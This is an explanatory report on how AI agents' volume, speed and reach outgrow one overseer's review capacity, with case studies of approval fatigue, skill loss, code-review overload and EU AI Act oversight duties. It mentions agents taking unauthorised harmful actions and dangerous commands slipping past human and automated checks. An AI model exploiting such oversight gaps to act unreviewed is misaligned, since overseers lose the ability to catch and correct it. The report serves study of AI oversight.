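# How AI Capability Can Outgrow Oversight by a Single User or Organisation

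## The argument and the four limits of a single overseer

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means watching what the system does, judging whether it is acceptable, and being able to stop or correct it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a summary and reads it before using it does all of this alone. Oversight is harder when a system works for hours on one request, runs in hundreds of copies at once, or exchanges messages with another company's software. These conditions have led to an argument in AI governance that organisations must share some of the oversight, because AI systems can do more, faster and in more places than any one user, company or regulator can monitor.

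The overseer is the person, team or organisation that carries out oversight. Individual oversight is oversight by one user or one organisation with only its own staff, tools and records. In shared oversight, several organisations pool information, staff, access or authority. A company is a developer if it trains an AI model and a deployer if it puts an AI system to work. An insurer that buys access to a model to sort claims is only a deployer. OpenAI is both, because it trains models and its researchers use coding agents in their own work.

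Most of the argument concerns agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the mechanism as a loop in which a language model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's text into actions and returns the outcomes to the model. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it. Without this checkpoint, an agent's action can take effect before anyone has read about it, whereas a chatbot's answer usually has no effect until someone acts on it.

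### The argument in steps

1. The amount of work that AI systems do, and the length of the tasks they complete without help, grow quickly.
2. One overseer's staff, their understanding and their field of view grow slowly.
3. Past some point, therefore, the systems do things that the overseer does not examine.
4. To close that gap, people must automate part of the oversight, share it among organisations, or hold capability back.

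The third step follows from the first two by arithmetic. The fourth is easier to dispute because it leaves out the option of accepting that some work goes unexamined, as every employer does with employees. How tolerable that is depends on how much harm one unexamined action can do. The case for sharing oversight also needs the premise that automation and restraint are not enough on their own.

### Four ways to fall behind

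The simplest of the four limits is volume, meaning that there is more work than the overseer can check. If a software company's agents submit 480 code changes a day and its reviewers can read only 120, the other 360 are either merged unread or left waiting.

One limit is speed, because a single overseer may not be able to stop an agent before it does harm. Suppose an agent with access to a shop's customer records misreads an instruction and starts deleting accounts. Even if an administrator sees the alert within a minute and cuts off the agent's access within five, the accounts may already be gone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully.

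Difficulty is a limit when the reviewer has the item and enough time to read it but still cannot tell whether it is right. A small exporter's manager might read an agent's draft of a contract under foreign law, find it fluent and sensible, and not notice that it lacks a clause any lawyer from that country would look for. More time with the draft would not help the manager much. Reid and colleagues give law as an example of a field where agents struggle because checking the work takes a qualified practitioner.

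Reach is the limit on what an overseer can see or control. Suppose a retailer's buying agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, and the price climbs for no obvious reason. The retailer can read its own agent's log, but it cannot read the supplier's instructions to the other agent or switch that agent off. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how far one organisation's control extends. Under "singular governance", one organisation governs every agent in the system. Under "federated governance", several organisations share an environment and a set of rules, and none can change the whole alone. Open environments, such as the public internet, have no central authority. The further a deployment moves from singular governance, the more its controls depend on agreements with other parties and on infrastructure that the deployer does not own.

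### The arithmetic of review capacity

Review capacity is the amount of AI output that an overseer's people can properly check in a given time. Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on review supply 60 hours between them. At 30 minutes an item, they check 120 items. If agents deliver 480, the team can give a quarter of them a full review, or it can spread its time evenly and spend seven and a half minutes on each. In general:

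load = arrivals × time per item ÷ reviewer time

Here the load is 480 × 0.5 hours ÷ 60 hours, or 4.

A load below 1 means that the team keeps up on average, though items can still wait a long time because they arrive unevenly. The simplest model in queueing theory has one reviewer, random arrivals, and review times that vary at random around their average. If that average is 30 minutes, an item waits an average of 30 minutes × load ÷ (1 − load) before its review begins, which is two hours at a load of 0.8 and nine and a half hours at 0.95. Once the load passes 1, the backlog keeps growing. In the example it grows by 360 items a day, and after a five-day week the whole team would need fifteen days to clear the 1,800 waiting items, even if nothing new came in.

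If nothing may go ahead without review, the agents' useful output drops to the 120 items a day that the reviewers can check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a similar warning from the developer Anthropic, which expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if its staff cannot review code as quickly as its model, Claude, writes it. If unreviewed work may go ahead, the team must either review everything less thoroughly or leave some of it unreviewed. Hurried review makes automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it independently.

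Fully checking a random quarter of the items has a different weakness, which is that it can easily miss a rare fault. If 5 per cent of the 480 items, which is 24, contain a serious fault, and a full review always finds it, the team catches about six a day and misses about eighteen, but it quickly learns that something is wrong. With a failure rate *p* and *n* independent random checks, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 90 checks give a 99 per cent chance when 5 per cent of the work is bad, and that 17 are enough when a quarter of it is bad. Random sampling therefore exposes a widespread fault, but it would miss a single disastrous item among the 480 three times out of four.

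Each term in the formula has a corresponding remedy. Holding agents back reduces arrivals, and better tools shorten the time per item. Hiring adds reviewer time, and sharing review between companies may add some too, but merging queues does not in itself reduce the load. Two companies that each carry a load of 4 still carry a load of 4 after they merge their queues. Sharing helps only if they would otherwise have duplicated checks, as when many deployers test one model for the same flaw, or if one of them has spare reviewers.

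The formula only partly captures the remaining limits. Difficulty lengthens the time per item, in the worst case without bound. Speed imposes a deadline, so a team with a load of 0.5 can still be too slow if the damage takes seconds. An item beyond the overseer's reach never joins the queue, so a team can have a comfortable load without knowing the item exists. Sharing can help most with these items, because another organisation holds the missing record or the off switch.

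### From scarce attention to difficulty, and back

People worried about supervising machines before language models existed. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that more automation can make a system harder to oversee, notably because the people in charge lose mental sharpness. Her argument, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, applies even when the machine isn't intelligent.

AI researchers took up the subject under the name "scalable oversight". In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively when training AI models to behave as intended. By 2022 the emphasis had moved from the scarcity of human attention to the difficulty of judging an answer that the overseer could not have produced. Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined scalable oversight as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.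 Neither definition has much to do with reach, since a developer with full access to its own model can face both problems.

AI agents have made the volume of output a prominent concern again. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the quantity of AI output is in danger of overwhelming human oversight long before AI can produce work that experts cannot understand. They report progress on scalable oversight in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading developer using its protocols in production. They also know of no literature on extending *human* oversight to large volumes of AI output. Their claim about which problem comes first fits software well, where many people can read the code but few have the time. It fits less well in specialised fields where only a handful of people could judge the work, however much time they had.

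Reach became a pressing limit once agents began to work across company boundaries. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls, and that oversight can be overwhelmed before people can intervene. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, which found that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent goes wrong.

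### How fast the work is growing

The first step of the argument rests on measurements of how many agents the world's chips can run and how much each agent can do.

On the first point, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, combines chip sales with an index of how well chips run AI models. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. If the ten reviewers began with a load of exactly 1, and the number of items reaching them grew as fast as agent capacity, their position would change as follows.

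| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items a day | 120 | 552 | 2,539 |
| Minutes available per item | 30 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Reviewers needed for full review | 10 | 46 | 212 |

The fourfold overload in the earlier example would occur after about eleven months. The table is an illustration, not a forecast, because owners may leave capacity idle and much of what agents produce needs no human check. The same caution applies to the estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) that computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. The estimate is based on projected shipments of memory chips, and delays in building data centres could make that capacity available later.

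Figures on actual use are rarer. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the agents' work for OpenAI's researchers at OpenAI's API prices. Anything that doubles monthly grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so this pace cannot last long, but it shows how abruptly the load can rise inside one organisation. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work. Bodkin and colleagues explain that "leads" means the model completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. They add that the person does not have to understand the work to approve it.

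METR's "time horizon" measures how much a single agent can do. METR has skilled professionals complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success. It expresses task difficulty in human hours, and METR warns against reading it as how long an agent can safely run alone.

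In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown nearly sevenfold a year. Its earlier set of tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days. The length of the horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart, so METR added longer ones. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them.

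Outside analysts have tested the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. For an AI, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

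*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more damaging criticism. At an 80 per cent success rate, extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 times the horizon that OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This comparison weakens the claim that agents can already handle very long assignments in messy real conditions, but it does little to weaken the claim about volume. A thousand one-hour tasks still give a reviewer a thousand items to check, even though they do not add up to a thousand-hour task on METR's definition.

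The second step, that overseers grow slowly, is supported by less measurement. It rests mostly on the time it takes to hire and train people, and a rich company could challenge it by spending more. METR's work is a small example. An evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, each an attempt by a model at a test task, and several people check the runs that look like cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR says it can't promise full coverage because its capacity is limited, and after its May 2026 update it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon.

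### Two objections

Critics can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion that organisations must share oversight. Many would say that the checking can be done by AI monitors, which are AI systems that read another system's actions or reasoning and flag what looks wrong. Monitors work at machine speed, and the chips that run more agents can also run more monitors. Checking is also often easier than producing. For example, a computer can run a set of tests on new code in seconds. If monitors cut the human time per item as fast as agents add items, the load never passes 1.

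This is a serious reply where success is easy to verify, as it often is in software, but it is weaker where checking takes judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations that METR's staff did not consider useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks are closely related to monitoring, though neither is the same as it. A monitor also reads only the records that its owner can supply, so automation alone does not give an overseer access to more of them.

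The other objection is that poor management is to blame. An incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a serious action that nobody had authorised, may simply result from permissions wider than the task required or an alert that nobody answered. On this view, a company that launches enough agents to produce 480 items a day, with ten people to review them, has chosen a load of 4 and could have chosen a lower one on its own. Capability still matters, because a more capable agent does more damage with the same carelessly granted permission. Good management by one company also doesn't extend to other companies. In the July 2026 intrusion that involved OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, each company held only part of the evidence.

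The cases that follow test both objections. If AI checking is enough, an organisation with good monitors should catch serious misbehaviour by itself and in time to stop it. If management is the cause, the overseer should have been able to prevent each failure with its own staff, tools and records. Several of the key incidents involved models under test, not released products, so they are better evidence of what such systems can do than of how often ordinary users encounter such behaviour.

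## One person supervising agents: approval requests, attention and skill

The simplest way to oversee an agent is to make it stop and ask for approval. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code proposes a command, perhaps to install a package or delete a folder, and the user approves or refuses it before it runs. The user sees each risky action in time to prevent it, so speed and reach are not the problem. Someone who receives 100 requests a day and spends ten seconds on each needs about 17 minutes, which is a tiny load by the formula for review capacity, but the formula holds only if the user checks the hundredth request as well as the first.

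### How approval becomes a habit

Most approval requests are harmless, and reading each one delays the user's work. After a long run of them, many people click "approve" without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93 per cent of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent.

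A high approval rate does not prove inattention. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed, so they do not approve everything, although a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

An experiment commissioned by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session. They may have cared less about a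 test environment than about their own files, and some may not have recognised the danger. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made this check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, where it replaces most permission requests.

Many users had already chosen to skip approval requests. In June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off.

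Users who do read a request see the agent's answer before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a recommendation they see first. Automation bias adds to this effect. Someone who has watched an agent get fifty things right starts to take the agent's choice of a command as evidence that the command is safe.

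Mitchell and colleagues' main thesis is that oversight "degrades the overseer", meaning that people get worse at supervising a capable agent the longer they do it. Part of the problem is that the user must both finish the work with the agent's help and police the agent. They add that responsibility for oversight falls almost entirely on users, who have few tools for it.

### Losing track of the work

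A user judging an agent's request to delete a folder has to know what the folder contains, what the agent has done so far and why the agent is asking to delete it. Researchers who study automation call this knowledge "situation awareness". Programmers gain it while writing code by hand, but a supervisor has to piece it together from the agent's plans, logs and explanations. These arrive faster than anyone can read them and do not always match what the agent did.

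Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee AI agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and nearly all 17 used agents several times a week.

The researchers found that developers oversaw agents in four ways. Before handing over a task, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent may never delete. They planned the work with the agent, often in small pieces that they could test separately. They could watch the agent work but rarely did, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly. Afterwards, they reviewed the result.

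Reviewing the agent's code took developers more effort than reviewing their own. One developer, who had struggled to change even a font size, said, "my understanding of it is very surface level". Each correction also required another full review, because the agent might have changed something else.

To save time, the developers relied on four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and file lists for anything odd, and when the work was unfamiliar, they trusted the agent. One developer made the effort to review the code but didn't know the language well enough to judge it. They had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

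These shortcuts work best when the plan, tests and summary are independent of the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrote all three, one misunderstanding can affect them all. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, but interviews cannot show how many faults the shortcuts let through. Not everyone always used them. One developer approved every line because colleagues would need to know exactly how the code worked. The sample leaned towards heavy users at rich companies who gave agents fairly small tasks, and longer tasks may well be harder to supervise. Mitchell and colleagues cite the study in support of their thesis, but Passi worked on both papers, so they are not independent.

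### Losing the skill to judge, or never gaining it

A lack of skill takes much longer to repair than a lapse of attention. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people who use AI while learning something new end up less able to check it. They recruited 52 mostly junior software developers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. Each had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Some were randomly assigned an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, mostly on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts.

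The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though Anthropic's summary of the study describes it as "17% lower". Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.738 (*p* = 0.01). If scores are roughly normally distributed, a random member of the group without AI would outscore a random member of the AI group about 70 per cent of the time. The gap was widest on debugging, which is close to what a supervisor of coding agents does. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

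Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to debug or verify code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
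| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. Even so, the people who had the assistant check their code scored lowest, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise AI with more AI.

Shen and Tamkin measured what people failed to learn in a single sitting, not what experienced people forget over years. The evidence for lasting decline in skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely on Bainbridge's 1983 argument, research on other kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer competitive programmers practise differently from earlier ones, but its tests could not establish that AI was the cause.

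Surveys give mixed evidence on whether working with AI weakens the skills needed to supervise it. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers' answers suggested that they read and review code less when they work with AI, which would give them less practice at what supervision requires. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, of whom 36.9 per cent described work that had previously been beyond them. Developers in that survey also reported learning new skills with AI. Neither survey tested whether respondents could spot an agent's mistakes.

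Mitchell and colleagues also worry that poor supervision could shape how agents behave, because companies often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training may produce more such plans, which then get even less scrutiny. This is plausible, but they do not demonstrate it in a working product.

### What would strengthen the check

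An organisation can fix much of this without help from another. Mitchell and colleagues want agents to make users think at selected moments. Software could prompt users for their own view before showing the agent's recommendation, which would counter anchoring. It could also group related actions into one batch and interrupt only for consequential ones. Employers could rotate supervisors, enforce breaks and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also give approval power to someone who does not benefit from approving quickly, and stop rewarding staff for output alone.

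Many of these ideas come from research on older technology, and it is still largely unknown how well they work with agents. Users may also dislike them. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that do less to curb their overreliance.

Some critics expect the problem to fade as people get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a longer plan unfolds. This difference would make adaptation harder, but it doesn't show that adaptation would fail. Others hope that better explanations and logs will address the problem. The reply to them is stronger, because an explanation can be wrong and the user can anchor their judgement to it.

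The software developer Simon Willison would rely less on the user's attention. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the automated check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He wants a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This limit works even when the user is tired, but it also rules out some useful work. For example, an agent with no access to a company's live database cannot repair it.

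### Approving less and intervening more

Approving every action may never have been good supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by a user's 750th session. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among new users to around 9 per cent among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic infers that users change their method with experience, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Supervision then depends on their being able to step in.

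A person's attention is limited, so making ten decisions carefully may well prevent more harm than making a hundred by reflex. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four agent sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but he goes back to reviewing each item when the work affects other teams.

The interruption figures are weak evidence that this happens in general. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development* observes that experienced users do not intervene much more often than new ones, and that a 9 per cent rate leaves 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent) and to deal with an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Those users were clearly present, but they might not have caught a dangerous command.

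Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The lower rate is also evidence for the automated check rather than for selective intervention by a person.

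A selective supervisor and a disengaged one look much the same, since both let nearly everything through, but they differ in where their attention goes. A selective supervisor should take longer over complex or risky work, ask for more information as the stakes rise, and step in before damage occurs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking these signs, along with whether a person's rate of disagreement falls over a long session. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the user catches them.

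Planted errors give the clearest evidence, because the experimenter knows the right answer. A fair test would randomly assign people to approve every action or to intervene selectively, plant the same errors in the same tasks, and measure the harm done before anyone stopped the agent. The study of 1,053 testers covered only people approving every action. Monitoring reviewers this way at work has drawbacks, because an employer could use the results to judge staff, and staff could lengthen their recorded review times by leaving a window open.

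A user working alone could hardly gather this evidence. If a user gets 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, they would see a dangerous command once every ten working days on average, and would need about 200 working days to see twenty. A developer can pool results from thousands of users, while a deployer can more easily find out which mistakes did damage. This is a reason to share information about how well people supervise agents, even when each person still decides what to approve.

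### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

European law already divides the work between companies, at least formally. The EU's AI Act sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The supplier can build in the means of oversight, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

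The people overseeing the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

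Article 14 mentions automation bias but requires only that overseers be able "to remain aware" of it. Awareness is a weak defence for someone reviewing their sixtieth request of the afternoon, and a stop button helps only if that person notices a reason to press it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the law also requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where the law considers it disproportionate.

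A company's compliance is also hard to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address a requirement for "effective" oversight. It is far easier for an inspector to confirm that a stop button works than that a tired person will use it. Planted errors could help too, though Article 14 sets no minimum share that an overseer must catch.

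These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products that EU safety law already regulates. Many everyday coding agents fall outside both groups, so their users will depend on what developers and employers choose to provide.

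## Software written faster than people can review it

A company can divide review among many people, so it should cope with volume better than a single user. Software is a good place to test this because programmers keep detailed records of their changes. They usually submit new code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before someone merges it into the shared code. Researchers can later see who wrote and reviewed each change and whether anyone undid it.

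### How much code AI writes at the leading developers

Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026). In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Bodkin and colleagues cite executives who say AI writes 80 per cent of the code at OpenAI and 75 per cent at Google.

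Research has not sped up 45-fold, because writing code is only part of the job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint inside the company. Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law, a computing rule that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and became 45 times faster, the whole job would go slightly less than twice as fast.

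Estimates of the real gain are about that size. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, started from an earlier Anthropic figure of eight times as much merged code per day. He
 concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if each line was as good and concise as before. METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For oversight, the growth in code matters more than the growth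 in progress, because reviewers have to read the code.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* claims that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development. "Leads" means AL4 on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. According to the Chinese news report IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages for July. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so the 26 per cent is Claude's estimate of its own role. The same method gave less than 1 per cent for February, and placed no work at AL5.

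A person supervising at AL4 can judge the work by its outcomes alone. A researcher might see that an experiment scored poorly, ask Claude to try something else, and approve the version that scores well without reading any of the code. Some researchers say they now work much like this. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who said Anthropic was at a stage of AI adoption where people manage development "by exception", stepping in only when something seems wrong. These are individual remarks, and no leading developer publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what they approve.

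### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. It provided records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis.

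Output did double, though it took ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they began using it with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same that month. In their more cautious model, adopting AI and continuing to use it multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, so the researchers could not tell whether AI caused it. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces.

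The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. If reading time rises in proportion to the median length, the load per reviewer grew about 3.5-fold. The company coped mainly by handing review to AI. The table applies the researchers' percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Start | End |
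|---|---|---|
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Of these, with no human review | 11 | 99 |
| Of these, with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |

People kept reviewing code and commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no colleague had looked at rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Those silent approvals may have followed careful reading, but busy people approving out of habit would produce the same pattern.

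He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. A company can do all of this alone. It can also hire more reviewers, but the load per reviewer here doubled in little more than a year, so doubling their number would have delayed overload by only about a year at the same pace. Naito (2026) gives the general rule in *Flow-by-Flow*. If the load grows by a fraction *g* each year and capacity is otherwise fixed, multiplying capacity by *k* postpones overload by ln *k* ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. At 30 per cent growth, doubling capacity postpones it by 2.6 years.

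### What the revert rate measures

The researchers checked whether thinner review had let more faults through, partly by measuring reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, often because it broke something. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and a developer's own share did not rise after they adopted AI. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same collection of code. The researchers take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that the measures could miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

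A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of patching it. Suppose 4 per cent of changes are faulty, and people notice half of those and undo every one they notice. The revert rate is then 2 per cent. If 8 per cent are faulty and people notice only a quarter, the rate is still 2 per cent. The revert rate can therefore stay flat while the code gets worse and people pay less attention. Even if the share of faulty changes and the share noticed both stayed the same, 3.1 times as many changes would contain 3.1 times as many unnoticed faults.

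AI may also have made patching more attractive than reverting, since an agent can write a fix in minutes. At the April 2026 level of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones.

The steady revert rate is evidence against the bleakest prediction, because if the company had been shipping many obvious failures, customers would have complained and engineers would have reverted the changes. It is weak evidence about less obvious faults, such as an undiscovered security hole. A better test would be to give experts random samples of code from before and after the change in review, without telling them the dates, and ask them to look for faults in both.

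### More code than releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. This is consistent with the doubling that He and colleagues measured, because developers merge changes before they release a product.

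Releases may have grown less than coding activity because people still have to test code and decide what is worth releasing. If so, that would help oversight, since a company would still have a checkpoint where it could catch problems. Another possibility is that much of the extra code adds little that users want. In either case, more activity now goes into each release. At the upper end of the estimates, activity is 2.8 times as high and releases are 1.3 times as high, which is about 2.2 times as much activity per release. Someone who inspects software only at release therefore has much more to check in each product, as well as a few more products.

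### Review comments in open-source AI projects

Leading developers keep their code private, but open-source projects make their code and reviews public. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 collections of code from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. To find AI-written changes, they looked for labels added by AI tools, accounts belonging to coding agents, and names that some tools give their drafts. By the second quarter of 2026, they could trace AI in 17 per cent of pull requests. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no trace.

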